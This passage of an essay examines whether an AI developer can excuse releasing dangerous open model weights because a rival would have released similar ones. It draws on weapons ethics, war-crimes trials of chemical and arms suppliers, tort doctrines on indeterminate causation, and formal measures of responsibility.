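Timing also matters, as it did in the earlier calculation of expected difference. Suppose that B has an 80 percent chance of publishing in six months and, very generously to A, that every misuser will choose A's model once both are available.

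| What A does | Expected harm over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Publishes now | 240 |
| Never publishes | 216 |
| Publishes only if and when B does | 144 |

Publishing now does more harm than never publishing. A's model is a third less dangerous than B's and completely replaces it, but the six extra months and the chance that B would never have published outweigh that improvement. A's best option is to keep its model ready and release it only if B releases first.

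A has some reason to release first, because the first model out may gain a following that later ones can't win back. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), developers have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, and they may not want to start again with another. But if A's model is ready, A can release it within days after B's, before many people have built anything on B's. A developer that publishes half a year before its dangerous rival probably has some other reason.

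### Whether open releases drive out rivals

So far, open releases seem to have attracted competitors more than discouraged them. In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Chinese open models such as DeepSeek's and Kimi K2 had influenced the company's decision to release gpt-oss. According to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*, he said that without that release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models."

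*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes a similar case from October 2026. Within one week, Mistral and the New York company Reflection announced new models, and Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either company had released its own. All three were competing with Chinese models that had been out for months.

It is harder to tell whether users have switched. A year after gpt-oss came out, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, seven of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were Chinese open models, Mozilla reports. OpenAI's release didn't stop people from using its Chinese rivals, but their share might have been larger without it. Finding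 out would require following the same users before and after a release.

Mozilla's survey gives some reason to expect people to add models instead of swapping them. Half of the developers surveyed used both open and closed models, 29 percent used only open ones, and 21 percent used only closed ones. These figures compare open models with closed ones, whereas A and B both publish their weights, but a developer who already uses both kinds can presumably add another model.

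Downloads are also weak evidence about the most dangerous models. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, summarises a Hugging Face report from the summer of 2026. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, had 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion had 1 percent. If thousands of people replaced a small Chinese model with a small American one, M would still have the same choices.

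The same report found that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released between January and July were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some had extra training, and others were compressed or converted to run on particular chips. Releasing such an adaptation hardly displaces the Chinese model, since the two are largely the same. It may even make the Chinese model available to more people.

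### Whether A's model stays safer

A model that refuses more requests on the day of its release isn't necessarily safer in M's hands, because M can train the refusals away. A would have to show that its model is less useful for attacks than B's after a competent person has tried to remove the safeguards from both. There seems to be little public evidence of this kind. OpenAI's finding that two open Chinese models did about as well as gpt-oss on practical biology supports the replacement excuse, but not the claim that gpt-oss was safer.

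Competition makes this condition harder to meet. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a model built for coding and doing long tasks on its own. A company needs these abilities in its model to win users from the Chinese developers, but an attacker needs the same abilities to break into computers. A could leave out biology, which most customers won't miss, more easily than hacking.

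A also cannot assume that its rival's model is more dangerous just because of where it comes from. If Moonshot's cut in hacking data made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking, an American developer who publishes an alternative that is better at hacking has made things worse.

### Whether this was the reason

Gardner thinks that people can justify an act only by reasons they acted on, so A would have to have published at least partly to displace B's model. OpenAI has a fairly good claim to have done something like this. Its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), released with gpt-oss, says that for undecided countries open weights will be "an incentive to build on democratic AI and not autocratic AI." Altman said that the Chinese models weren't the only factor in the decision but "loomed large." Gardner's view allows for other motives, as long as this one was real.

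OpenAI certainly had other motives. Four months before the release, one outside observer told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it stayed away from open models. According to the same article, OpenAI had once given Chinese competition as a reason *against* publishing, because Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models. In a July 2026 interview transcribed by CNBC (2026), Altman says of Chinese open models getting very good, "I think that's fine." He may have changed his mind, or he may not have wanted to sound worried while promoting a new product.

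OpenAI's stated concern was whose values and technical standards the world would adopt, which also has little to do with people like M. That could be a good reason to publish. If a government can influence what a popular model tells millions of people about politics, a freer alternative may be valuable. A can weigh this benefit against the harm M does, but it doesn't reduce that harm, and it isn't evidence that M would have done more damage with B's model.

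Other reasons for publishing have even less to do with displacing a worse model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, lists commercial interest, scientific progress, preventing a concentration of power, and freedom. These reasons could justify a release even if B didn't exist, and they don't require A's model to be less dangerous than anyone else's.

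### Kalashnikov's rifle and Szilard's bomb

Weapons designers gave displacement justifications long before AI companies did. *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, by the philosopher Forge, begins with the inventor of the AK-47, who said in 2006 that it upset him to see people use his rifle to kill peaceful civilians. He calmed himself by remembering that he had designed it sixty years earlier to protect his country. Forge thinks this is little comfort, because a design outlasts the rifles built from it, and anyone with the materials and skills can use it to build more long after the emergency that justified it has passed.

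Forge holds that nobody may knowingly equip other people to do unjustified harm, which he calls the means principle. This is his reply to a designer who might say that she only does calculations in a laboratory and never harms anybody. As he states it, the principle makes no exception for means that somebody else would have provided. He also denies that any weapon is purely defensive. A missile shield can protect an aggressor from retaliation as well as a country from attack.

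His example of the physicist Leo Szilard bears most directly on A. Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and from 1935 he pressed for research that would let the Allies build one as a deterrent. Nobody could reasonably doubt his motive. By the time the Allies had a bomb, it was clear that Germany didn't. Szilard and other scientists urged the American government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited island, but the government dropped two on Japanese cities. Like A, Szilard acted to prevent something worse, relied on a prediction about a rival that turned out to be false, and couldn't take back what he had helped to create. The cases differ in that Szilard wanted to deter a rival, while A wanted to displace a rival's product.

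Forge doesn't judge Szilard harshly, because the problem was less obvious then. He advises scientists to do weapons research only when their country faces an immediate threat, and to hold the patents collectively, licensing the designs until the threat has passed. Any remaining weapons should then be destroyed. He admits this may sound utopian.

### A defence of selling to anyone who can pay

*The Sniper and the Psychopath*, by the philosopher MacIntosh, defends the weapons industry with a parable. A sniper has wounded a soldier and shoots everyone who tries to rescue him. The soldier's comrades can't bring themselves to leave while he is alive, so they keep dying. One of them, a psychopath who cares only about getting home, shoots the wounded man, and the rest escape. MacIntosh thinks this outcome is better than if they had all died, and better in one respect than if the other survivors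 had killed him themselves, because they are not guilty of killing him.

He thinks arms makers play a similar role. Societies sometimes need weapons, and people who are content to make them for profit spare everyone else from having to do it. He is comparing the industry's motive to the psychopath's, and he adds that most people he has met in the industry are thoughtful and conscientious. On this view, George can refuse the job with a clear conscience and leave chemical weapons to his keener rival. MacIntosh therefore welcomes the replacement whom the older chemist gives as a reason for George to accept.

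MacIntosh also argues that it can be good to sell weapons to whoever can pay. If two countries are fighting a war that would otherwise never end, and neither is clearly right, selling a decisive weapon to the richer one would end it. He expects richer societies to be better on average, because rights, the rule of law and freedom from corruption help economies grow. He considers price a fairly reliable guide to which side deserves the weapon, whereas a seller who tried to judge this himself might be misled by his prejudices.

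The obvious objection to MacIntosh's argument about price is that it isn't reliable enough. Oil can make a brutal government rich, and a decisive weapon can help that government conquer a neighbour that was in the right. Even if MacIntosh is right about weapons, his argument doesn't extend to open weights, because nobody has to outbid anybody for a free download. M and the hospital he attacks can both get A's model on the same afternoon, whether or not M comes from a rich or decent society.

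Forge's principle also needs some adjustment. He says that the word "knowingly" causes no trouble for weapons laboratories, because weapons are made to kill people and destroy things. The word is harder to apply to A, most of whose users will write software or summarise documents. A knows that it is providing the means to harm only in the sense that it knows some users will do harm. If that were enough to make A blameworthy, it would make the makers of kitchen knives blameworthy too. The principle applies with more force as a model's dangerous abilities grow and as A learns of them from its own tests.

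Forge's worry about designs, however, applies even more strongly to weights than to rifles. Someone with Kalashnikov's design still needs steel and a workshop, while a copied model can run on rented computers. His proposal that scientists license their work and recall it after the emergency is also less utopian for AI. A company that hosts its model can already do something similar by withdrawing access when a danger appears. If A mainly wants to give ordinary customers an alternative to B's model, it could offer them a cheap hosted one. This wouldn't help a hospital that can't send its records outside, or a country that doesn't want to depend on a foreign company. A needs to publish something for those users, but it could often be a smaller model that M would have no use for.

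## How courts treat suppliers who could have been replaced

Courts have tried several men who sold poison gas, chemicals or guns to people who used them on civilians. One man's lawyer argued that the killing would have gone on without his client, but the court still sentenced the client to death. Civil courts, which decide who pays for a loss rather than whom to punish, have had to work out what to do when either of two people could have caused the loss and nobody knows which one did.

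### Four defendants nobody needed

Stewart's *Overdetermined Atrocities* (2012) describes four kinds of people who could say that an international crime would have happened without them. The Dresden bomber crews are the simplest case. They all did much the same thing at the same time, as members of one organisation. They are principals because they dropped the bombs themselves.

The companies that did business with South Africa's apartheid government did not belong to a common organisation, and if one had left, another would have replaced it. When South Africans sued some of them in the United States, those companies argued that without them apartheid merely "would not have occurred in the same way." Stewart notes that the same problem can arise inside a company. If a board of 15 votes 8 to 7 to help the regime, each of the eight could have prevented it by voting the other way, but if the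 vote is 14 to 1, none of the 14 could have prevented it alone.

Thomas Lubanga led a militia in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted him of recruiting and using child soldiers. His lawyer said the soldiers who made him their leader hadn't needed him.

Viktor Bout sold weapons to both sides in Angola's civil war, which killed at least 500,000 civilians. "If I didn't do it, someone else would," he said after an American court had convicted him of trying to sell weapons to Colombian rebels. Stewart finds this hard to contradict, given the world market in arms. But he adds that only a few dealers could have got weapons into Angola at the time, so Bout was less certain to be replaced than a company in South Africa would have been.

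A is most like Bout, since it supplies the principal and has only a few rivals. Stewart suggests a way to distinguish Bout's case from that of the bomber crews. To find out whether an act caused a harm, we should imagine a world without the act and change as little else as possible, which means not adding things that other people might have done instead. Dresden still burns without the bombs from one plane, because the other planes are already overhead. But the fighters lack Bout's weapons if we remove his deliveries, because no other dealer has delivered any.

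By this method, A's release is a but-for cause of M's attack if B has not yet published. If B's weights are already public, M can still use them in the imagined case where A releases nothing.

Stewart isn't satisfied with this. He asks about a dealer who is already pressing Angolan warlords to drop Bout and buy cheaper, more damaging weapons. It is hard to say whether that dealer's sales are something we would be adding. The same difficulty arises with a rival who has finished weights and a scheduled release date. Supporters of the NESS test also exclude what other people would have done but didn't. Stewart objects that they don't explain why it should matter that the harm came through one man if another would certainly have taken his place.

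### Zyklon B

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch and Stabenow, a firm that arranged supplies of the pesticide Zyklon B. *The Zyklon B Case*, a law report of the trial, sets out the evidence against each man. The firm was the exclusive agent for the gas east of the Elbe. According to the prosecution, by early 1944 the firm was arranging for nearly two tons a month to go to Auschwitz.

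Bruno Tesch owned the firm. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had seen Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders, who wanted to kill Jews with prussic acid, the main ingredient of Zyklon B. According to the bookkeeper, Tesch had proposed releasing it in a closed room, as one does with vermin, and had offered to train the SS. A stenographer said Tesch had told her that the gas was being used on people and had seemed as shocked as she was, but Tesch denied both accounts.

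There was no direct evidence that Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, knew. But Weinbacher ran the firm while Tesch travelled, up to 200 days a year, and the prosecutor argued that Weinbacher must have read the same reports and noticed the size of the deliveries. Joachim Drosihn, the senior technician, inspected delousing chambers and had nothing to do with sales.

Tesch's lawyer suggested that the gas used at Auschwitz may actually have come from other firms, in which case Tesch would have contributed nothing to the murders there. The prosecutor replied that Tesch's firm had a monopoly in the area. His lawyer used the replacement excuse only after the court had found Tesch guilty. Asking for a lighter sentence, he said the SS would certainly have achieved its aims by other means if Tesch had refused.

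The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death, and the British executed them. The court did not explain what it thought of the excuse. It may have rejected it outright, or thought it trivial beside the scale of the killing. But its legal adviser, the judge advocate, had told the court that it needed to be sure of only three facts, none of which concerned whether the SS could have bought its gas elsewhere: that Allied nationals had been gassed with Zyklon B, that this firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew what it was for.

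The judge advocate also said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, if he had no power to influence or prevent the deliveries. The court acquitted him. Guilt therefore depended on whether a man could have affected his own firm's deliveries, not on whether he could have saved the victims. A's directors could have stopped A's release, even if they could not have stopped M. A technician at A with no say over releases is more like Drosihn.

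### Van Anraat and the suppliers who pulled out

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,100 tons of the chemical thiodiglycol. Iraq turned it into mustard gas, which it used against Iranians and its own Kurdish population. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution hadn't proved he knew that Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurds, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*.

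In *Aiding and Abetting and Causation in the Commission of International Crimes*, Sluiter and Yau follow the question of causation through van Anraat's appeals. The first court required proof that his chemicals had gone into the gas used in the particular attacks he was charged with. It found enough proof, partly because there was good evidence of how Iraq had handled incoming chemicals. The appeal court relied more on how much Iraq had needed him. According to its judgment, which the European Court of Human Rights quotes at length in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he had supplied at least 38 percent of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988. The other suppliers had stopped by 1984, and from 1985 Iraq depended on him completely.

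Van Anraat could not easily argue that another supplier would have replaced him, because he had carried on after his rivals pulled out under international pressure. The appeal court mentioned this when it explained why he deserved a long sentence, and raised his sentence to 17 years. A developer that publishes a dangerous model after its rivals have decided to hold back is in a similar position. If courts treat a supplier more harshly for being the only one, they might treat one of many somewhat more leniently, though no court had to decide that here.

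The judges also assumed that van Anraat had no sympathy with Iraq's aims and acted only for money. That didn't excuse him, so A can't count on its dislike of M's plans to excuse it either. But van Anraat knew who he was selling to. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 2009. JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009) reports that the court thought his role as sole supplier, which continued after the gas attack on the town of Halabja, showed that he participated intentionally. The court took six months off his sentence because the proceedings had taken so long. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his final application.

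A Dutch court also ordered Van Anraat to pay the state 540,000 euros of his illegal profits, according to *Dutch businessman Van Anraat has to pay back illegally obtained profits*, a notice from Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm representing 17 victims. Each victim sought 25,000 euros for their injuries. Making a supplier hand over his profits seems reasonable even if he could have been replaced, because he has no claim to the money even if the victims would have been no better off without him.

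### Kouwenhoven's guns

Guus Kouwenhoven ran timber companies in Liberia while Charles Taylor was president. He delivered weapons to Taylor's forces, lent them staff and let them hide arms on his premises. In 2006 a Dutch court convicted him only of breaking trade sanctions. An appeal court acquitted him of all charges in 2008 because of problems with the witnesses, but the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in 2010. In 2017 another appeal court sentenced him to 19 years for complicity in war crimes, and the Supreme Court confirmed this in 2018. By then he was fighting extradition from South Africa, whose Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed two of his appeals in September 2021, according to Lawyers for Human Rights' *Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa dismisses Kouwenhoven’s appeal* (2021).

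The court that convicted Kouwenhoven said very little about causation, which his lawyers hadn't raised. Sluiter and Yau find this troubling because soldiers can use rifles lawfully, whereas gassing a town is always a war crime. The court did not establish how many of Taylor's weapons came from him, or whether any of those were used in the murders and rapes he was charged with. It seems to have been enough that he increased the risk of such crimes.

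It was also enough that Kouwenhoven accepted the risk of war crimes. The court found that he knew how violent Taylor's fighters were and, in the words of the UCALL Blog, had "consciously accepted and made peace with" that risk. A also knows that some of its users will do harm. If accepting any known risk were enough, A and most arms makers, car makers and chemical companies would be liable. But Kouwenhoven accepted a high risk from a particular armed group with a record of atrocities, whereas A accepts what may be a small risk from each of millions of strangers.

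### Help that need not be indispensable

These Dutch convictions rest on a rule that rejects part of the replacement excuse. Under Dutch law, an accomplice's help must have furthered the crime or made it easier, but it need not have been indispensable. The international tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda set a higher standard, a "substantial effect" on the crime, but they also accepted that accomplices could be guilty even if the crime might have happened without their help.

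Sluiter and Yau report that one of the Yugoslavia tribunal's first judgments treated help as substantial if the crime would most likely have gone differently with nobody in the accused's role. On this reading, judges consider whether the role mattered rather than whether somebody else would have filled it. M needed a supplier of weights, and A was that supplier, so B's readiness to take over is irrelevant.

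However, the tribunals often state the rule differently, saying that the accused's help need not have been "a condition sine qua non", meaning something without which the crime would not have happened, but that it "must have made a difference." Stewart thinks this is at best unhelpful and at worst incoherent. If the judges have another theory of causation in mind, he thinks they should say which. If they mean that a person can make a difference to a crime without causing it, he thinks that is nonsense, because the only way to contribute to a result is to help cause it.

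His complaint is fair, because in a full-replacement case A's release makes no difference in the ordinary sense. A defence lawyer could quote the tribunals' phrase in A's favour, but a prosecutor could respond with the half before it.

The International Criminal Court hasn't settled how much effect help must have on a crime. Sluiter and Yau find that some of its judges have required a substantial effect, others any effect at all, and others only that the help be given for the purpose of facilitating the crime. This last test would make the replacement excuse irrelevant, but A would not be liable under it, because A had no such purpose.

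Sluiter and Yau propose a compromise for mass atrocities. Courts should normally require proof that the help had an effect, but if such proof is impossible, they could convict someone who took a serious risk. They would first consider whether the help could have made a difference, how likely it was to be used lawfully, whether it went directly to the criminals, and how important it was compared with other people's help. Under this proposal, A would have a much stronger defense than van Anraat because most of A's users are harmless, A gave M nothing directly, and B offered the same thing.

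Stewart, by contrast, worries that dropping the requirement that help be necessary could make guilt too broad. When demand for phones and games consoles pushed up the price of the mineral coltan before Christmas 2001, armed groups in Congo fought harder over the mines. If people can be guilty just for being part of a large enough set of causes, it is hard to explain why those who bought the consoles are innocent.

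### When nobody can tell whose model it was

Suppose someone uses an open model to attack a hospital, costing it $10 million, and the attacker's machines are never found. Companies A and B had both published weights suitable for the attack, and 30 percent of misusers choose A's. A criminal court would probably have to acquit both companies, because neither is proven to have helped. American civil courts have been more inventive, usually in cases unrelated to computers.

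In a Minnesota case from 1920, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway said that the other fire would have destroyed it anyway. The court held that the railway was still liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. Otherwise, when two careless people each start a fire big enough to burn down a house, the owner could recover nothing from either. In a similar Wisconsin case a few years later, the court suggested that the answer might be different if the other fire had been natural or much larger. (Ravizza would presumably disagree about the natural fire, since he thinks Betty is responsible for her avalanche although the glacier was about to collapse by itself.)

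This rule would help the hospital only if the attacker had used both models together, because a model he didn't use would not have contributed to the harm.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired at a quail in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which of them had fired it. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that it wasn't his shot. If the hospital could show that both A and B had been careless in publishing, a court might likewise require each company to prove that the attacker had used the other's model. A company that hosts its model could check its records. A has no such records, so it would find this very hard to prove.

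The rule is less fair when there are many possible culprits. In *Summers*, each hunter was about 50 percent likely to have fired the shot. With ten developers, each is on average only 10 percent likely to have supplied the attacker. The hospital may also be unable to sue developers in other countries.

Around 200 companies sold DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage that later caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it. The daughters usually couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took decades earlier. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay in proportion to its own share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question. Over many cases, each company should pay for roughly as much harm as its own pills caused.

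| Rule | What the attacker did | What A might owe the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Merged fires | Used both models, either of which was enough | Up to $10 million |
| *Summers* | Used one, and nobody knows which | Up to $10 million, unless A proves it was B's |
| *Sindell* | Used one, and nobody knows which | $3 million |

A developer that pays the full amount can usually try to recover part of it from the other. *Sindell* divides damages the same way as Barry and Øverland's proposal. But DES was the same drug whoever made it, while A's and B's models may differ a good deal in how useful they are to an attacker. Market share would also have to mean each developer's share of misusers, which is much harder to measure than downloads. Many American courts have refused to follow *Sindell* even for drugs.

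None of these rules lets A avoid liability by arguing that the attacker could have used B's model. In one kind of case, though, a defendant owes less because the harm was inevitable. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric*, a New Hampshire case from 1932, a boy lost his balance on a bridge, grabbed a badly placed electric wire and was electrocuted. The court held that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the company had cost him very little of his life and so owed little. A could make the same argument if a hospital attacked with A's model was about to be attacked with B's. But if publishing such a model was careless, the hospital would then have had a claim against B, so reducing what A owes would leave the hospital with less than if A had kept its weights private.

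### Another person's crime

All this assumes that A can be liable for a crime that someone else chose to commit. In American law, a third person's deliberate crime often ends the liability of those whose carelessness made it possible, but not if the risk of such a crime is what made their conduct careless. A landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door can't avoid liability by saying that the burglar chose to come in. If A's own tests showed that its model could break into hospital networks, the risk of an attack on a hospital should have made A hesitate to release it.

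Courts have been reluctant to hold companies that sell to the general public liable for how others use their products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe shooting victims a general duty to market guns more carefully. It also refused to divide liability by market share, because guns aren't identical and the companies hadn't all sold them in the same way. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by knowingly letting Islamic State use services they offered to everybody. A developer that publishes model weights could argue that it also offered the same thing to everybody. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a platform can remove a terrorist's account, but a developer can't take back weights it has published.

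### Another model doesn't count as "elsewhere"

The definitions in California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, address something close to the replacement excuse. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

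The definition excludes risks from information a model provides if the public can already get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model (a large AI model trained for general use). A developer can therefore disregard the risk from information in a public textbook, but not from information available only through a rival's model. Like Meta's 2026 baseline, this rule prevents each release from making the next one look safer.

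The exception covers only information, so it doesn't help a developer whose model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. SB 53 mainly governs what developers must disclose. It doesn't make a release unlawful just because the model is dangerous, or set out who must compensate victims.

### From liability to blame

Legal rules serve purposes that have little to do with blame. The hunters in *Summers* were equally careless, but only one hit anybody. The court did not find that both had injured the victim, but it held both liable because it seemed worse to leave an innocent man with nothing. Kouwenhoven was acquitted and later sentenced to 19 years in prison for the same conduct in Liberia, because the courts viewed the evidence differently. There can also be good reasons not to punish blameworthy people. Stewart notes that requiring causation lets people do risky but useful things without fear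 of punishment unless harm results.

Judges in several legal systems thought that a supplier could be guilty of helping with a crime that might have happened without him. This is still some evidence against premise 4 of A's argument, that one is responsible for a harm only if one makes a difference to it. But the judges seldom explained why, and the suppliers they convicted knew much more about their customers than A knows about M. The trials are therefore better evidence that being replaceable doesn't excuse someone who is otherwise to blame than that A is to blame.

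## How blame is divided, and whether people act on the excuse

A may accept that having a replacement doesn't excuse it, but still argue that its share of the blame must be small. M chose to attack the hospital, a stranger may have posted a version of the model without its safeguards, a website distributed the files, and B was about to release an equally capable model. If the blame for an attack is a fixed amount divided among everyone involved, each additional party reduces A's share.

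### Whether blame is a pie

In 1985, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman objected to dividing responsibility into shares. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, quotes him as saying that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". More than one person can be fully responsible for the same harm. Another philosopher, Kaiserman, later named the mistake the pie fallacy.

In the case of the two assassins, either man's bullet would have killed the president. The first assassin aims, fires and kills, just as he would have done alone. If the second man's presence reduced the first's guilt, a murderer could make himself less guilty by bringing a second shooter.

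Kaiserman agrees with Zimmerman about this case but thinks he went too far in saying that other contributors never matter. Suppose it takes both bullets to kill the president. Zimmerman points out that a shot always depends on other conditions, such as a clear line of fire, and he treats the second bullet as one more of them. Kaiserman thinks the clear line of fire is only a background condition, whereas the second bullet is a cause. The first assassin therefore only partly caused the death and is less responsible for it. The first assassin would be responsible to exactly the same degree if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by accident, so the reduction doesn't depend on anyone else being to blame.

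M's guilt doesn't reduce A's either, at least not directly. Kaiserman imagines a man who lights the fuse of a bomb. The fuse goes out, and a passer-by with his own grudge relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if his fuse had burned all the way down, but the same would be true if lightning had relit it. So A can argue that it is less responsible because of how much work M still had to do after downloading the weights, but not just because M acted wrongly.

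Compensation is more like a fixed total than blame is, because the hospital shouldn't collect more than it lost. A court can therefore divide compensation by market share without dividing the blame.

Kiener uses Zimmerman's point to argue that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people. Many philosophers have the opposite worry. They fear "responsibility gaps", harms for which nobody is responsible because nobody could foresee or control what the system did. In Kiener's view, a person has to answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. When a self-driving car crashes, the people who have to answer for it may include the programmers, the testers, the designers of the warning lights and the owner who fitted tyres with less grip on wet roads.

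An attack with A's weights would produce a similar crowd, including the executives who approved the release and whoever removed the safeguards. It wouldn't include B if M never used B's model, because Kiener doesn't count a back-up that never operated. He admits that the crowd is itself a problem, since nobody has time to question everyone and picking out a few people seems arbitrary. One partial solution is to start with the most responsible people, but that requires a way to measure responsibility.

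### One divided by k + 1

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a measure of responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame*. If an act was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If the act wasn't a cause, its degree of responsibility is zero.

Suppose eleven people vote and the winner gets six votes to five. Any one of the six could have changed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch before one voter's choice decided the election, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

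If M uses A's weights while B's are in reserve, k is 1, because B dropping out is the only other change needed for the attack to depend on A.

| Case | k | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One of six voters in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 |
| One of eleven voters in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 |
| A, with no rival | 0 | 1 |
| A, with B in reserve | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, with nine rivals in reserve | 9 | 1/10 |

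The figure of 1/2 depends on how one describes the case. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only who threw, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, one can hold fixed that Billy's didn't. Whether the bottle breaks then depends on Suzy alone, and her degree is 1. But Billy has perfect aim, so it may be unreasonable to imagine that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy still misses. If one rules this out, her degree is 1/2 again.

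A's score changes in the same way. It is 1 if we hold fixed the fact that M never downloaded B's weights, and 1/2 if we insist that he would have. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, says there isn't necessarily a right description, and counts this as an advantage because people can then argue about which one fits the world better. That is a good answer when people disagree about the facts. But A and the hospital might agree about every fact, including what M would have done, and disagree only about whether that should count, which the formula can't settle.

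Chockler and Halpern use "blame" slightly differently, to mean the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Suppose one of the ten rifles in a firing squad has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The man who has it is responsible to degree 1 and the others to degree 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B will publish on the same day, and expects M to use A's weights either way. If A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 when B is in reserve and 1 otherwise, A's degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. If B is certain to publish, it is 0.5. Lepora and Goodin's measure of how central a contribution is gave 0.2 and zero for the same two cases. Their measure therefore clears A completely when B is certain to publish, whereas a single rival can reduce A's degree of blame by at most half.

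### What the number leaves out

Kaiserman thinks that Chockler and Halpern commit the pie fallacy, and the two approaches do give opposite answers in some cases.

| How M attacks | A's responsibility, by Kaiserman's reasoning | By Chockler and Halpern's formula |
|---|---|---|
| With A's model, when there is no other | Full | 1 |
| With both models, when either was enough | Full | 1/2 |
| With both models, when M needed both | Partial | 1 |

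Kiener, following the philosopher Sara Bernstein, traces this kind of disagreement to different ideas of causation. If causing a result means supplying the force that produces it, someone who supplies enough force alone has done more than someone who supplies half. If it means making a difference to whether the result happens, the person whose half was indispensable has done more.

Kaiserman's answer seems better as an account of blame, since an assassin hardly seems to become half as guilty when a second one turns up. Chockler and Halpern's formula is better at showing who could have prevented the harm, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it. They also mention a case it handles badly. A person who casts the only vote and a person on the winning side of a 100–99 vote both get a degree of 1, but the second will probably feel less responsible.

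By design, the formula excludes intentions and alternatives. Chockler and Halpern say President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision would also require considering his alternatives. A developer that published its weights because it wanted hospitals attacked would get the same score as A.

The basic formula also ignores the size of each person's contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999, both get the same score. Likewise, a developer whose model did nearly all the work of an attack could score no higher than one whose model translated a few messages, if the attack needed both.

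People seem to allocate responsibility in a way that qualitatively resembles the formula, according to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016). In 2010, the psychologists Gerstenberg and Lagnado studied how people allocate responsibility in teams. But people may judge this way because they commit the pie fallacy, so the resemblance doesn't show that the formula is right.

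### Eight people and eight mice

People who feel less responsible in a group may also behave worse in one. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech tested this by offering 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. Everyone first watched a video of mice dying in gas.

Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group chose. Each could again take €10, but if even one person in the group did, eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent took the money, including at least one person in every group, so all the groups' mice died.

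(The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would otherwise have gassed. The researchers told participants this only afterwards, so those who killed a mouse had a replacement excuse they didn't know about.)

Open weights follow the same rule as these groups, because one release is enough for M even if every other developer holds back.

Falk and colleagues explain the choices with a model. Let the €10 be worth 1 to someone, let c be how much she minds the mice dying, measured in the same units, and let p be the chance that nobody else in the group takes the money. If she takes it, she gets 1 − c. If she refuses, the mice still die unless everyone else refuses too, so she expects −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is better for her when c is less than 1/p. A person who decides alone has p = 1, so she refuses if the mice matter more to her than €10. If she thinks p is 10 percent,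 she refuses only if they matter more to her than €100.

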